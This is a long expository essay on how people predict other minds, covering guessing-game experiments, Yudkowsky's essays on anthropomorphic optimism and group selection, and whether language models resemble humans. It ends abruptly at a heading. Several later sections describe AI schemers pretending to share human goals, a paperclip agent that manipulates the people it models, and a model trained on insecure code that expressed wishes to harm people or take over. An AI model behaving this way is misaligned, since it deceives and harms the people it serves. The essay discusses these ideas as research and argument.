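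The chain stops only at 0. If everyone guesses 0, nobody can gain by guessing something else, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. Fully rational players who all know that the others are rational would reach it at once. They would see that two thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so nobody should guess higher than that. If nobody does, two thirds of the average can't be more than 45, and so on down to 0.

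The game comes from John Maynard Keynes's 1936 comparison of the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. He thought that some people reason to the third degree, trying to predict what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and that a few go further.

### Guesses that cluster

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel had 66 German students play in groups of 14 to 16. Their average first guess was 37.2, and none guessed 0. About 26 percent guessed between 30 and 37, close to the one-step answer, and 24 percent guessed between 20 and 25, close to the two-step answer. Only 2 percent were near the three-step answer. When Nagel changed the target to half the average, the clusters moved to where the same steps would put them (25 and 12.5), so the first result wasn't just due to a preference for the number 33.

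Economists explain these clusters with level-k reasoning, a model in which each player assumes that opponents think exactly one step less than she does. A level-0 player guesses at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

But a single guess is weak evidence of how someone reasons. A student who guesses 22 may have taken two steps, or he may just like the number. About 40 percent of the guesses in Nagel's experiment fell outside the clusters.

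In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had 88 students play 16 different games, with a new partner each time and no feedback. Each player had her own target and her own range of allowed guesses, and she earned more the closer her guess came to her target times her partner's guess. Suppose you must guess between 100 and 500 and your target is 0.7. Your partner must guess between 300 and 900 and his target is 1.5. If you think he will guess at random, you expect 600 on average and guess 420. If you think he is a one-step thinker, who assumes that you guess at random, he will expect 300 from you and guess 450, so you guess 315. If you think three steps ahead, you guess 441, and the equilibrium guess is 500.

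Over 16 such games, each way of reasoning produces a pattern that would be very hard to match by accident. Forty-three students matched one of the patterns exactly in at least seven games. Of these, 20 were one-step thinkers, 12 were two-step thinkers, 3 were three-step thinkers, and 8 played the equilibrium.

The students had to look up the limits and targets on a screen, so Costa-Gomes and Crawford could also see what information each one used. With this extra evidence they could reliably classify 55 of the 88 students. Only one of the 55 seemed to respond to the mix of guesses that the other players actually made. The rest followed simpler models of their partners, or the equilibrium, which few partners played.

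The other 33 students fitted no pattern reliably. *Who is Strategic?* describes an experiment with similar two-person games in which the usual approach could classify an even smaller share of participants, only 30 percent. So level-k reasoning describes some people very precisely but may not describe most people.

### Opponents of several kinds

It seems odd for a player who thinks two steps ahead to believe that everyone else thinks exactly one. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let her expect a mixture instead. They assume that the number of steps people take follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts that depends only on the average, written τ. The share of players who take *k* steps is

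f(*k*) = e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!

The share of players who take *k* steps is τ/*k* times the share who take one step fewer, where τ is the average number of steps. High numbers of steps are therefore rare, as one would expect if each step takes up more working memory. With an average of 1.5 steps, 22 percent of players take none, 33 percent take one and 25 percent take two.

A player in this model knows the relative numbers of people who think less far than she does, but believes that there is nobody else. A two-step player thus considers only the 22 percent and the 33 percent. She scales them up to add to 1, which gives a weight of 0.4 to the naive players and 0.6 to the one-step players. She expects an average of

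0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40

and guesses two thirds of that, or 26.7. The table continues the calculation and compares it with level-k reasoning. The last column gives the share of players whose existence she overlooks under the cognitive hierarchy model.

| Steps | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess | Share of players overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average | (makes no forecast) |
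| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78% |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 | 44% |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 | 19% |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 | 7% |

If people did reason this way, the group would average 33.5 and the best guess would be 22.3. The two-step player expects too high an average because she leaves out the 44 percent of players who think two or more steps. Players who think further ahead overlook fewer people, so their guesses are closer to 22.3. Under level-k reasoning, a player who takes many steps does worse in such a group, because she assumes everyone else thinks just one step less than she does.

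Camerer and colleagues estimated the average number of steps of thinking in 24 sets of results from guessing games. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.6 for American high school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In 60 games of other kinds, the median estimate was 1.55, and they suggest that assuming an average of 1.5 steps would give reliable predictions in many new games.

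The model also shows how the number of players can affect cooperation. Suppose a stag hunt pays each player 1 for the stag and 0.4 for a hare. With one partner who chooses at random, a player has an even chance of catching the stag, so she hunts stag. With two such partners, who must both join in, her chance drops to a quarter, so she hunts hare. Players who think more steps ahead expect these choices and make the same ones. Most people should therefore cooperate in pairs but not in threes, and experimenters have found that larger groups tend to hunt hare.

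The cognitive hierarchy model does badly on the two-player guessing game, in which the guess nearer two thirds of the average guess wins. The lower guess is always nearer, so a guess of 0 can never lose. If people think 1.5 steps ahead on average, the model predicts that 78 percent will think at least one step and choose 0. Camerer and colleagues concede that far fewer do. In a later experiment at the University of Edinburgh, only 16 of 72 students chose 0 in at least one of two such games. Choosing 0 requires no forecast of the opponent, so most of the students must have missed something about the game itself.

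### Opponents who think further

In both models, a player assigns zero probability to opponents who think as many steps ahead as she does, or more. Under level-k reasoning, a two-step thinker in a group of three-step thinkers guesses 22.2, while they guess 14.8. The target is then about 10, so she loses to all of them.

The same levels of reasoning appear in lying, as Costa-Gomes and Crawford note. A credulous listener believes what he hears, so a dishonest speaker lies to him. A more suspicious listener expects the lie and does the opposite of what the speaker seems to want. But a speaker who expects that suspicion can fool him by telling the truth, because the listener assumed that the speaker would think no further than a simple lie.

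A predictor who uses her own mind as the model would have this blind spot because, to work out in detail what a three-step thinker would do, she would have to take the third step herself. In simulation theory's terms, she runs her own reasoning to predict her opponent, and the reasoning she attributes to the opponent stops at least one step before hers does. Imagining different beliefs or desires for the opponent can't fix this, because the difference is in the number of steps.

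Camerer and colleagues assume that players believe everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead than they do, partly because people are overconfident about their skill relative to others. A version of the model in which players realise that some others think as far ahead as they do fitted five sets of data worse. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) reports experiments testing for a similar tendency to underestimate how well others respond to their incentives, which appeared in some games but not all.

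### Telling people that the opponent is stronger

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, tested how people play when told that their opponents are likely to think further ahead. New York University students played the two-thirds game for 10 dollars in groups of eight. Some played against one another, some against seven economics graduate students who they were told had training in such games, and some against seven computers that picked numbers at random.

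The average guess was 35.1 against other undergraduates and 28.6 against the graduate students. No one guessed below 1 against undergraduates, but 10 percent did against the graduate students. Against computers that guessed at random, 49 percent gave roughly the one-step answer, which is correct in that case, compared with 25 percent against undergraduates. The average guess against the computers was 34.3, almost the same as against undergraduates, although the guesses were spread differently.

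In a further experiment, 54 students at the University of British Columbia each made eight guesses, for groups that ranged from seven computers to seven graduate students. The average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers. But a little more than half of the 54 seemed to choose at random, so the drop came from the rest.

These results show that a person's guess does not directly measure how far she can think. Someone who guesses 33 may be able to take several more steps but doubt that the others will. The game theorists' average of 3.7 steps may likewise reflect both their own ability and how many steps they expected the other game theorists to take.

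Agranov and colleagues point out that the level-k model doesn't cover a player facing graduate students. They extend it by assuming that she treats any stronger opponent as exactly one level above her. A two-step player who would guess 22 against her classmates expects the graduates to guess about 14, so she guesses 9.5. This explains why guesses fell, but it lets her take two more steps than the original model allowed.

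In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) proposed a model in which people still reason only a limited number of steps. People behave as if they compare the effort of each further step with what it might gain them, and stop when it isn't worth it. Their choice depends on how far they have reasoned and, separately, on how far they expect the opponent to have reasoned.

In one game, two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets at least 20 extra, and if they name the same number, each gets 10 extra. Someone who ignores the opponent names 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18, and three to 17. Suppose a woman can take three steps. She names 18 against someone she thinks will take only one step, and 17 against someone she thinks will take two. If she hears that her opponent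 is a brilliant strategist, she still names 17, because she hasn't conceived of anyone going lower.

Her choice can also depend on what she thinks the opponent believes about her. Suppose she can take five steps and thinks he can take three. If he knows she is the stronger player, he will take all three steps and name 17, so she should name 16. But if he thinks she is a beginner who will name 19, he will name 18, so she should name 17. Being underestimated leads her to take fewer steps, even though she can still take five.

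Alaoui and Penta grouped students by subject of study or test score and told them which group their opponent came from. The students generally played as if they had reasoned further when they believed their opponent was more sophisticated or when the extra reward was larger. Beliefs about the opponent mattered more when the reward was smaller.

Under Agranov and colleagues' extension, the students who guessed close to 0 against graduates may have gone beyond their usual depth because they trusted that a stronger player would go lower still. Under Alaoui and Penta's account, they could have reasoned that far all along but saw no point in doing so against their classmates. These students had been told how strong their opponent was, but Georganas and colleagues reported in 2011 that only some players adjust even then, and that neither quiz scores nor the players' own levels predict which ones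 will.

So people can allow for a stronger opponent, but in these games they know which direction to adjust, since a cleverer opponent guesses lower. A chess player who knows she is facing a grandmaster has no such rule. She can expect to lose, and perhaps decline to bet on the game, without knowing which move will beat her.

### Playing against language models

A person facing a language model knows less about her opponent than the undergraduates who faced graduate students did. She may not know whether the model will reason all the way to the equilibrium, imitate the way people play, or do something else. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested what people expect, using the two-thirds game with three players because, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, even a selfish player must forecast the others' choices.

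In April 2024, 72 students in Edinburgh played for a prize of 3 pounds, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against the students and 23 against the models. Half guessed lower against the models than against the students, and 38 percent guessed higher. The number who guessed 0 rose from three to eleven.

Most of these eleven explained their choice by what they thought the models would do. Six expected the models to reason their way to 0, for example because they had met similar problems. Four expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that everyone would share the prize. This is a strange expectation, because cooperating doesn't increase the players' total winnings, and people who shared the prize would each get only a pound.

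The evidence that the students treated models differently is weaker than the averages suggest. Every student played against people first, and guesses in this game tend to fall with practice, even when players don't learn the results. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first game of any kind that the students played. Without that session, the difference in average guesses shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros was still higher against models (16.7 percent, compared with 5.6 percent against people), but with only 54 students left, that difference was borderline significant (p = 0.066).

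ChatGPT and Claude both guessed 50, the average guess of a player who doesn't think about the others at all, though their explanations included some reasoning about the other players. Claude 2 worked out that the target could never be above 67, but then settled on 50 as a balance between too high and too low. ChatGPT 3.5 called its strategy by the name of a different game and recommended the middle of the range. The students who expected either model to guess 0 had credited it with far more steps of reasoning than it took.

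The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because anyone who guesses lower than two opponents with identical guesses wins. When both opponents guess 50, for example, a guess of 0 makes the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. So a student who suspected that two chatbots would give the same answer had a good reason to guess 0, even without crediting them with any strategic skill. The students' explanations suggest that few reasoned this way, though one expected the models to cooperate at least with each other.

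These results come from one game, with students mostly from quantitative subjects. The models that produced the two guesses of 50 were several generations old by 2026, so their guesses don't show how current models play. A newer model might recognise the game and answer 0 because that is the textbook solution, or it might answer about 20 because that comes closer to winning against people. Both answers would look sophisticated, so a player who assumed only that the model thinks further than she does wouldn't know which to expect. She would do better to ask the model the same question several times beforehand.

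## Predicting minds and processes that are not built like ours

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer known for his warnings about AI, argues in his 2008 essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism* that when people predict something very unlike themselves, the right answer often never occurs to them. By contrast, a student who can't tell whether a chatbot will guess 0 or 20 has at least thought of both answers. The essay now appears on the website Read the Sequences.

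If a tribe will soon run short of food, one member might suggest that every couple stop at one child. It would never occur to her that everyone could have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat one another's, especially the girls. There are far too many possible plans to consider, and most are useless, so an efficient brain comes up only with plans that are likely to rank high by its owner's preferences.

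When a person looks for a plan, her brain tends to suggest first the ones she would rank highly. This serves her well when she is planning for her tribe, and it does little harm when she is predicting another person, whose brain will come up with much the same plans. But a plan's rank depends on the standard used to judge it. A process that uses a different standard, or considers the options in a different order, may settle on a plan she never thought of, so the first plan that comes to her mind is no guide to what that process will produce. Yudkowsky uses the term "anthropomorphic optimism" for the mistake of expecting a non-human process to arrive at the solution a human would prefer.

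Lisa could correct her forecast about Frank and the coin toss by imagining that she enjoyed risk. That works because Frank faces the same two options she sees. Someone predicting a very different process can also imagine having different wants, but she will still be choosing among options that her own brain generated.

### Predators that hold back from breeding

Yudkowsky's main example comes from biology. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), he describes how Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and other biologists believed, before 1966, that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid using up their prey. Many biologists of the time explained behaviour by the good of the group or species. Tooby (2023) recalls in *On The False Allure of Group Selection* that some thought weak animals gave way to strong ones because this benefited everyone.

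It is hard to see how a gene for such restraint could spread. Yudkowsky uses foxes and rabbits to explain why, although the biologists were arguing about other species. A gene becomes more common when the animals that carry it leave more surviving offspring than the rest. A fox that raises fewer cubs than it could leaves more rabbits uneaten, but the cubs of other foxes will eat them. (Animals do sometimes have small broods for their own benefit. A mother may produce four big eggs instead of eight small ones because more of the young survive.)

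Some biologists answered that whole groups compete with one another, an idea called group selection. Suppose the foxes live in separate groups that rarely interbreed. Groups whose members hold back are less likely to run out of rabbits and starve, so they survive and send out foxes to settle the empty territories. This can happen, but only if

C / B < F_ST

C is the number of surviving cubs a fox loses by showing restraint, and B is the total number its neighbours gain. F_ST measures how closely the fox is related, on average, to those neighbours. If a fox gives up two surviving cubs and its neighbours raise four more between them, C / B is 0.5, so the gene for restraint will spread only if neighbouring foxes are, on average, more closely related than full siblings.

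Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which altruism reduced an animal's fitness by only 3 percent, and groups of altruists were twice as fit as selfish groups. With 25 animals in each group, both altruists and selfish animals survived. When the groups grew to 50, or the reduction rose to 6 percent, the selfish animals took over completely. Observations were even stronger evidence against the biologists, since the predators didn't restrain their breeding, and populations of predators and prey often crash.

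Yudkowsky thinks the biologists found the idea of balance in nature beautiful and then looked for a reason it would arise. Someone who built a toy landscape of foxes and rabbits would be annoyed if the foxes ate all the rabbits, and the obvious fix is to make foxes breed less. But he infers this from their theory and gives no evidence of how any of them arrived at it. The biologists didn't have the later mathematics of group selection, so they may simply have underestimated how strict the condition was.

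### What Wade's beetles did

A decade after the dispute, the biologist Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection in a laboratory. In Yudkowsky's account, which is tidier than Wade's actual results, Wade repeatedly selected insect populations with few adults, and the insects responded by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than by breeding less. The example is striking because the tribe member would never have thought of this plan.

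In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) bred populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Every 37 days he chose which populations would supply the next round, taking those with the most adults in one treatment and those with the fewest in another. In a control treatment, selection acted only on individuals within each population. After nine rounds, populations selected for many adults averaged 178 beetles and those selected for few averaged 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

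Biologists had known for decades before the experiment that flour beetles eat their own species' eggs, as *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* notes. Selection could only make the habit more or less common. On average, adults in the small populations ate fewer eggs and larvae than adults in the control populations. Wade found this surprising, because the small populations also did as well as the controls, or better, on the other traits that should have made them large.

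Wade found the explanation when he looked at the small populations one at a time. They had stayed small in different ways. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, some took longer to develop, and others laid fewer eggs. His results also don't appear to show that the cannibals preferred female larvae. Goldsby and colleagues report that cannibalism was higher when small groups were selected and lower when large ones were, which is closer to Yudkowsky's version but hard to reconcile with Wade's averages.

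Yudkowsky was right that selecting for small groups can produce cannibals, but he presented one of several outcomes as the only one. Some of Wade's beetle populations had fewer young, which is close to what the biologists had predicted. This doesn't support the biologists' prediction about wild predators, because the beetles did so only after Wade had repeatedly selected the small groups himself. But the experiment supports a milder conclusion than Yudkowsky's. The solution a human would prefer may be among the possible outcomes, and the mistake is to expect it without looking for the others.

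Supporters of group selection draw a different conclusion from experiments like Wade's. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Wade's student Charles Goodnight reviewed them and concluded that group selection had worked in every one. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he claims only that the conditions Wade created are very rare in nature.

### Why the error survives being pointed out

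Suppose a biologist says that evolution will make predators breed less because that is what he would do if he were designing them. If someone tells him that evolution doesn't work as he does, he loses his only reason for the conclusion. Yudkowsky predicts that he will keep the conclusion anyway and find a new reason for it, such as group selection. Yudkowsky has met the same response in arguments about AI. When he tells people that an AI need not reason as they do, they give reasons why any AI would have to.

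The new argument no longer contains the faulty step, so it is harder to criticise. But if the person originally reached the conclusion because they wanted it to be true, it is no more likely to be true than before. Yudkowsky calls this "optimism in, optimism out."

Yudkowsky explains the habit by human evolution. People who could persuade their tribe that what they wanted was good for everyone did better, and people argue more persuasively for what they sincerely believe. Their descendants therefore easily convince themselves that their own preferences follow from anybody's goals. This skill is useful with other people, who can change their minds, but no argument can affect which genes spread. The explanation is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it, and evolutionary stories like this are easy to make up. The pattern he describes could be real even if this isn't its cause.

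People can find good reasons for a belief after they already hold it. Mathematicians often feel sure of a result before they can prove it, and nobody rejects the proof for that reason. Yudkowsky agrees that an idea's origin doesn't make it false, but he faults the biologists for not asking what else group selection would favour once they had thought of it. Selection for small groups favours any trait that keeps a group small. If they had listed such traits, they might have thought of the cannibalism Wade found.

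### How many kinds of mind there could be

Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake about minds. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, he complains that film aliens may look strange but nearly always think like modern English speakers. He traces this to simulation, which he thinks people must rely on because a human brain is too complicated to predict by working out its mechanism. Simulation works between people because their brains are alike enough. In a species that reproduces sexually, each child combines genes from two parents, and the parts of a complicated organ wouldn't fit together if the parents had different designs for it.

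On this view, our ancestors never had to predict in detail a mind that worked differently from their own, and simulation can't make such predictions. A person who isn't angry can imagine being angry, but she can't imagine an emotion that no human has ever felt. In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky compared the space of possible minds to a giant sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny part of it.

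The picture suggests that an artificial mind would probably be far from ours, since almost all of the sphere is. This is called a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives an example. A very capable AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which are compatible with our survival. So unless we have good reason to think training picks out those few, we should expect the AI to have one of the other goals.

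In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize a related argument about AIs that secretly pursue their own goals while pretending to share ours. The argument is that we should expect such schemers because they could have almost any goal, whereas an honest AI could have only harmless ones. Belrose and Pope answer that similar reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to fit their training examples and then fail on new ones, because there are far more ways to fail than to succeed. In practice, the networks often do well on new examples. Critics respond that engineers first had to discover how to prevent such failures, and that nobody has yet discovered how to prevent scheming. Even if the critics are right, their case rests on what training does and no longer depends on the number of possible goals.

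In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist argument that proteins couldn't have evolved because hardly any of a protein's possible arrangements would function. The creationist argument assumes that arrangements are picked at random, but natural selection keeps those that work.

The chance of getting a humanlike AI depends on how developers choose among possible designs. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs and only one is humanlike. If developers picked at random, the chance of getting that one would be 0.1 percent. But if their methods were 1,000 times as likely to produce it as any one of the others, the chance would be 1,000 / (1,000 + 999), or about 50 percent. We can't learn which figure is closer to the truth by counting designs. Developers train language models on text written by people and keep the designs that do well at human tasks,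 so the models could end up close to human minds, however many other designs are possible.

Yudkowsky's argument about predators, which doesn't depend on counting anything, shows that a person who predicts an unfamiliar process by consulting her own preferences needs a reason to think the process shares them. Belrose and Pope's objection means she also can't assume the process doesn't share them.

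### Understanding people without feeling for them

In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky uses "empathy" for predicting others by simulating them and "sympathy" for sharing their feelings, as when someone winces at a friend's pain. The two usually go together in people. He thinks evolution built sympathy on top of empathy because this was a simple way to make people help their relatives and allies. He links both to mirror neurons, whose role in understanding others is disputed, but his distinction doesn't depend on them.

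An AI might not need empathy in this sense. A computer can run a separate model of a person, perhaps using quite different methods from its own reasoning, without letting the person's feelings affect its aims. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist. While it still depends on people, it learns what makes them friendly and does those things. It might even smile when it makes a paperclip, if that made people like it more. He suggests imagining yourself as such an agent would see you, as a machine with levers. Some levers produce coins, others fire a bullet, and the agent needs to know the order in which to pull them.

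If the receiver in the trust game were like this, it could predict perfectly that a sender would hand over her 10 dollars in return for a kind word, and then keep all 30. She could not judge from how well it understood her whether it would pay her back. With a human receiver, she might hope that understanding her disappointment would make him reluctant to cause it. But she could still have reason to trust the agent if it had something to lose. Yudkowsky accepts that unsympathetic beings might trade with us, and might keep treaties for fear of reprisals.

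The paperclip agent is a thought experiment, so it shows that an agent could understand people without caring about them, not that any existing AI does. It also does not show that an AI would have to predict us by theory. If the agent's separate model of a person followed the same principles as the person's own mind, Heal would count that as simulation. The important difference is that nothing the modelled person felt would change what the agent wanted.

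### Predicting by goals

People can also predict things without imitating them. Daniel Dennett, who doubted that pretending to be a suspension bridge could teach anyone about bridges, called one way of doing this the intentional stance. You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want given its purpose, and expect it to do whatever best serves those wants. For example, you can predict that a chess program will save its queen without knowing how the program works or imagining how it feels. Baker and colleagues' participants did something similar when they predicted the route of a dot they had been told was an alien.

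This seems to remove much of the difficulty, because if all that matters is that a thing pursues its goals efficiently, it makes no difference how unlike us it is inside. The intentional stance even works for Yudkowsky's foxes. If we treat each gene as though it wanted to leave as many copies as possible, we will correctly expect the foxes to breed as much as helps their genes spread.

The biologists could have used the stance and still gone wrong, though, because it doesn't specify which goal to assume. They treated predators as wanting a stable food supply for the group. They needed a theory, natural selection, to find out that the spread of genes was the better "goal". A machine doesn't always do what its designers intended, so the goal they had in mind may be the wrong one.

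Knowing the goal may also not be enough. Someone using the stance who knew that Wade was selecting for small populations could still have overlooked cannibalism, because she would have had to think of the options herself. The stance is therefore more reliable for predicting results, such as a grandmaster's win, than for predicting how they will come about.

### Reasons to expect some likeness

The economist Robin Hanson expects AIs to be less alien than Yudkowsky fears. He thinks people will design AIs to think and act roughly as humans do, because the AIs will have to fit into jobs and other social roles that people created for themselves. He also expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Hanson's reasons in an essay from the series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI".

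If Hanson is right, people could predict an AI much as they predict a bank clerk they have never met, by knowing what clerks do. But knowing the role helps a customer predict what the clerk will do at the counter, not what he wants or how he would act if he could take the money without consequences. Carlsmith similarly thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs trained to fit into the economy will have values like ours. He also doubts that laws would still protect people once AIs held most of the power.

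Another reason to expect some likeness concerns thinking rather than social roles. Nobody fully understands the abilities that let people learn almost any kind of task. An AI that could do nearly everything people can might share some of these abilities, since they may be the only ones that work, or the easiest to arrive at. People could then understand parts of its thinking by using their own minds as a model, just as one person knows what a coffee cup means to another.

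An AI might instead reach the same level of skill by other means. People would then have to predict it from its past behaviour, which could mislead them when it faced a new kind of situation. Some constraints might still apply to any capable agent. A valid proof is valid whoever writes it, and any agent that wants to reach an agreement has to offer the other side something. It is safer to expect an unfamiliar mind to be subject to constraints like these than to feel fear or loneliness. But people have known only one kind of highly capable mind, so some features that look universal may just be human.

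### Assuming that the other mind is strange

We can also be too sure that a mind is unlike ours. Hanson thinks people who worry about AI are partly responding to a general human fear of those who are different. Carlsmith accepts that this fear has a long and ugly history, but he points out that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, it is reasonable to fear him because of what you know about him, not merely because he is different.

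*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* accuses Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of lacking this kind of evidence about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours, and they support this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people now use contraception. Similarly, training might produce an AI whose aims differ from those its developers wanted.

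The analogy between natural selection and AI training shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but it is a weaker guide to how far an AI's wants will differ from ours. Natural selection acted on genes, which only set up the way a brain learns, and each person's brain then learned from its own surroundings. AI training directly adjusts the network that stores what the AI has learned, and developers can see some of the AI's behaviour and correct it. These differences might make AIs closer to what their developers want, but they don't guarantee it.

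The case of the predators can't settle this either. It shows that intelligent people confidently misjudged a process that worked differently from their own minds, which is a good reason to distrust a forecast based only on what the forecaster would do. But the forecast could still turn out to be right. Someone who instead predicts that an AI will do the opposite of what she would do is still relying on her own preferences, and the AI might do the same thing she would for different reasons.

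## How humanlike language models are

A person who predicts a language model by asking what she would prefer has a reason to think it shares her preferences, because its developers trained it on an enormous amount of text that people wrote. She would have no such reason if she were predicting evolution. Researchers disagree about how good the reason is for language models, and since 2025 they have run many tests that bear on the question.

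### The assistant as a character

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict text. Doing this well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model must take account of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The resulting model, called a base model, can continue a speech, a forum argument or a short story in the voice of whoever seems to be writing.

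In the next phase, post-training, developers adjust the model using dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. In work published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly picks out and refines a character the model could already produce. On this view, the model is like an author, and a user is talking to one of its characters, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar hypothesis, in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, and warns that the result could be a patchwork with values its developers never intended.

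On this view, predicting a chatbot is like predicting a character in a novel. Readers can often tell what David will do by imagining being him, although he was invented by an author who knows how such people behave. But they have to imagine being the character, as Gordon's actor does, and the Assistant is an odd character to imagine because it draws on fictional AIs as well as people. When researchers started a Claude model's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, which is the aim of Yudkowsky's imaginary agent and a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal.

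The character view also explains some results that had surprised researchers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. A person who secretly puts security holes into someone else's program is probably malicious in other ways too, and Marks and colleagues think the training made the Assistant more like such a person. If so, training on the same code should do less harm when the user has asked for insecure code, because supplying it is then no sign of malice. Researchers tried this, and the model did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches him to act rather than to bully. But they were explaining results that were already known, which supports their view less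 than a successful prediction would.

Studies of the activity inside language models suggest that the Assistant's traits come largely from pretraining. According to Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, certain patterns of activity in a model control its character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that researchers found such patterns in the model OLMo-3 after only 0.22 percent of its pretraining and could still use them to steer the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could read emotions from a base model's activity as accurately as from a post-trained model's. These findings don't show that a model produces an angry reply by anything like the process that produces one in a person.

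### Copying the output without the process

A sober actor can play a drunk convincingly. Similarly, a language model may write what a person would write without working the way a person does. If so, a user's predictions about the model may be right in every case she has checked and wrong in the next one.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) describes language models as very powerful pattern matchers. If a researcher tells a model to answer as a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer, it imitates what such a person might say, based on traces in its training text. This imitation may be good enough for subjects people have written about a great deal. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model should do well on text that resembles its training text, but that two sentences can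 have nearly identical wording and opposite meanings.

These arguments don't settle the matter, because a good enough imitator might have had to learn the principles by which people think, and according to Heal, following the same principles is enough. Finding out whether models follow them requires experiments, especially in situations where a mere imitator would probably fail.

### Ten million human choices

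In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a model designed to imitate people in psychology experiments. They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 experiments, all written out in words. Centaur then predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than models psychologists had built for particular tasks. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that Centaur's developers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition and weakened the claim when they published. Pirolli thinks it is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

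Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds on two slot machines. She chooses the left one for 55 rounds, then switches to the right one because the left has stopped paying. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But a computer that started on the left machine and followed this rule would never switch.

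*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur by having it make its own choices in three tasks. In the first, the better of two options paid out 80 percent of the time and the worse one 20 percent, and after 50 rounds they swapped. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. Llama, the model Centaur was built from, predicted choices less accurately but adapted more as expected. In the second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur didn't reproduce this. The third task, which wasn't in Centaur's training, required players to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changed. Centaur made many more errors than people do. The paper covers only three tasks, and in the first it compared Centaur with a simple mathematical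 model of learning rather than with real players.

Other critics suspect that Centaur mostly exploits patterns in each person's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu, and separately Liu and Ding, found that it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or left little besides the earlier choices, but each team looked at only four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested them on about thirty experiments. They replaced what participants saw and the feedback they got with generic placeholders, but kept the earlier choices. This destroyed 75.7 percent of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance. So the models were using the content of the experiments, although part of the drop may be because the masked text was unlike anything in their training.

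Oh and Gobet also measured how well the models' success carries over to new experiments. Their scores can be converted into the typical probability that a model gave to the choice a person made. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this was 48 percent before training on Psych-101 and 59 percent after. A model 23 times larger reached only 60 percent. In eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, the eight main models ranged from 36 to 45 percent, and only three of the fourteen models did better than the best model that hadn't trained on human choices. Training thus taught the models much more about the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 than about people in general.

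### Changing a few letters

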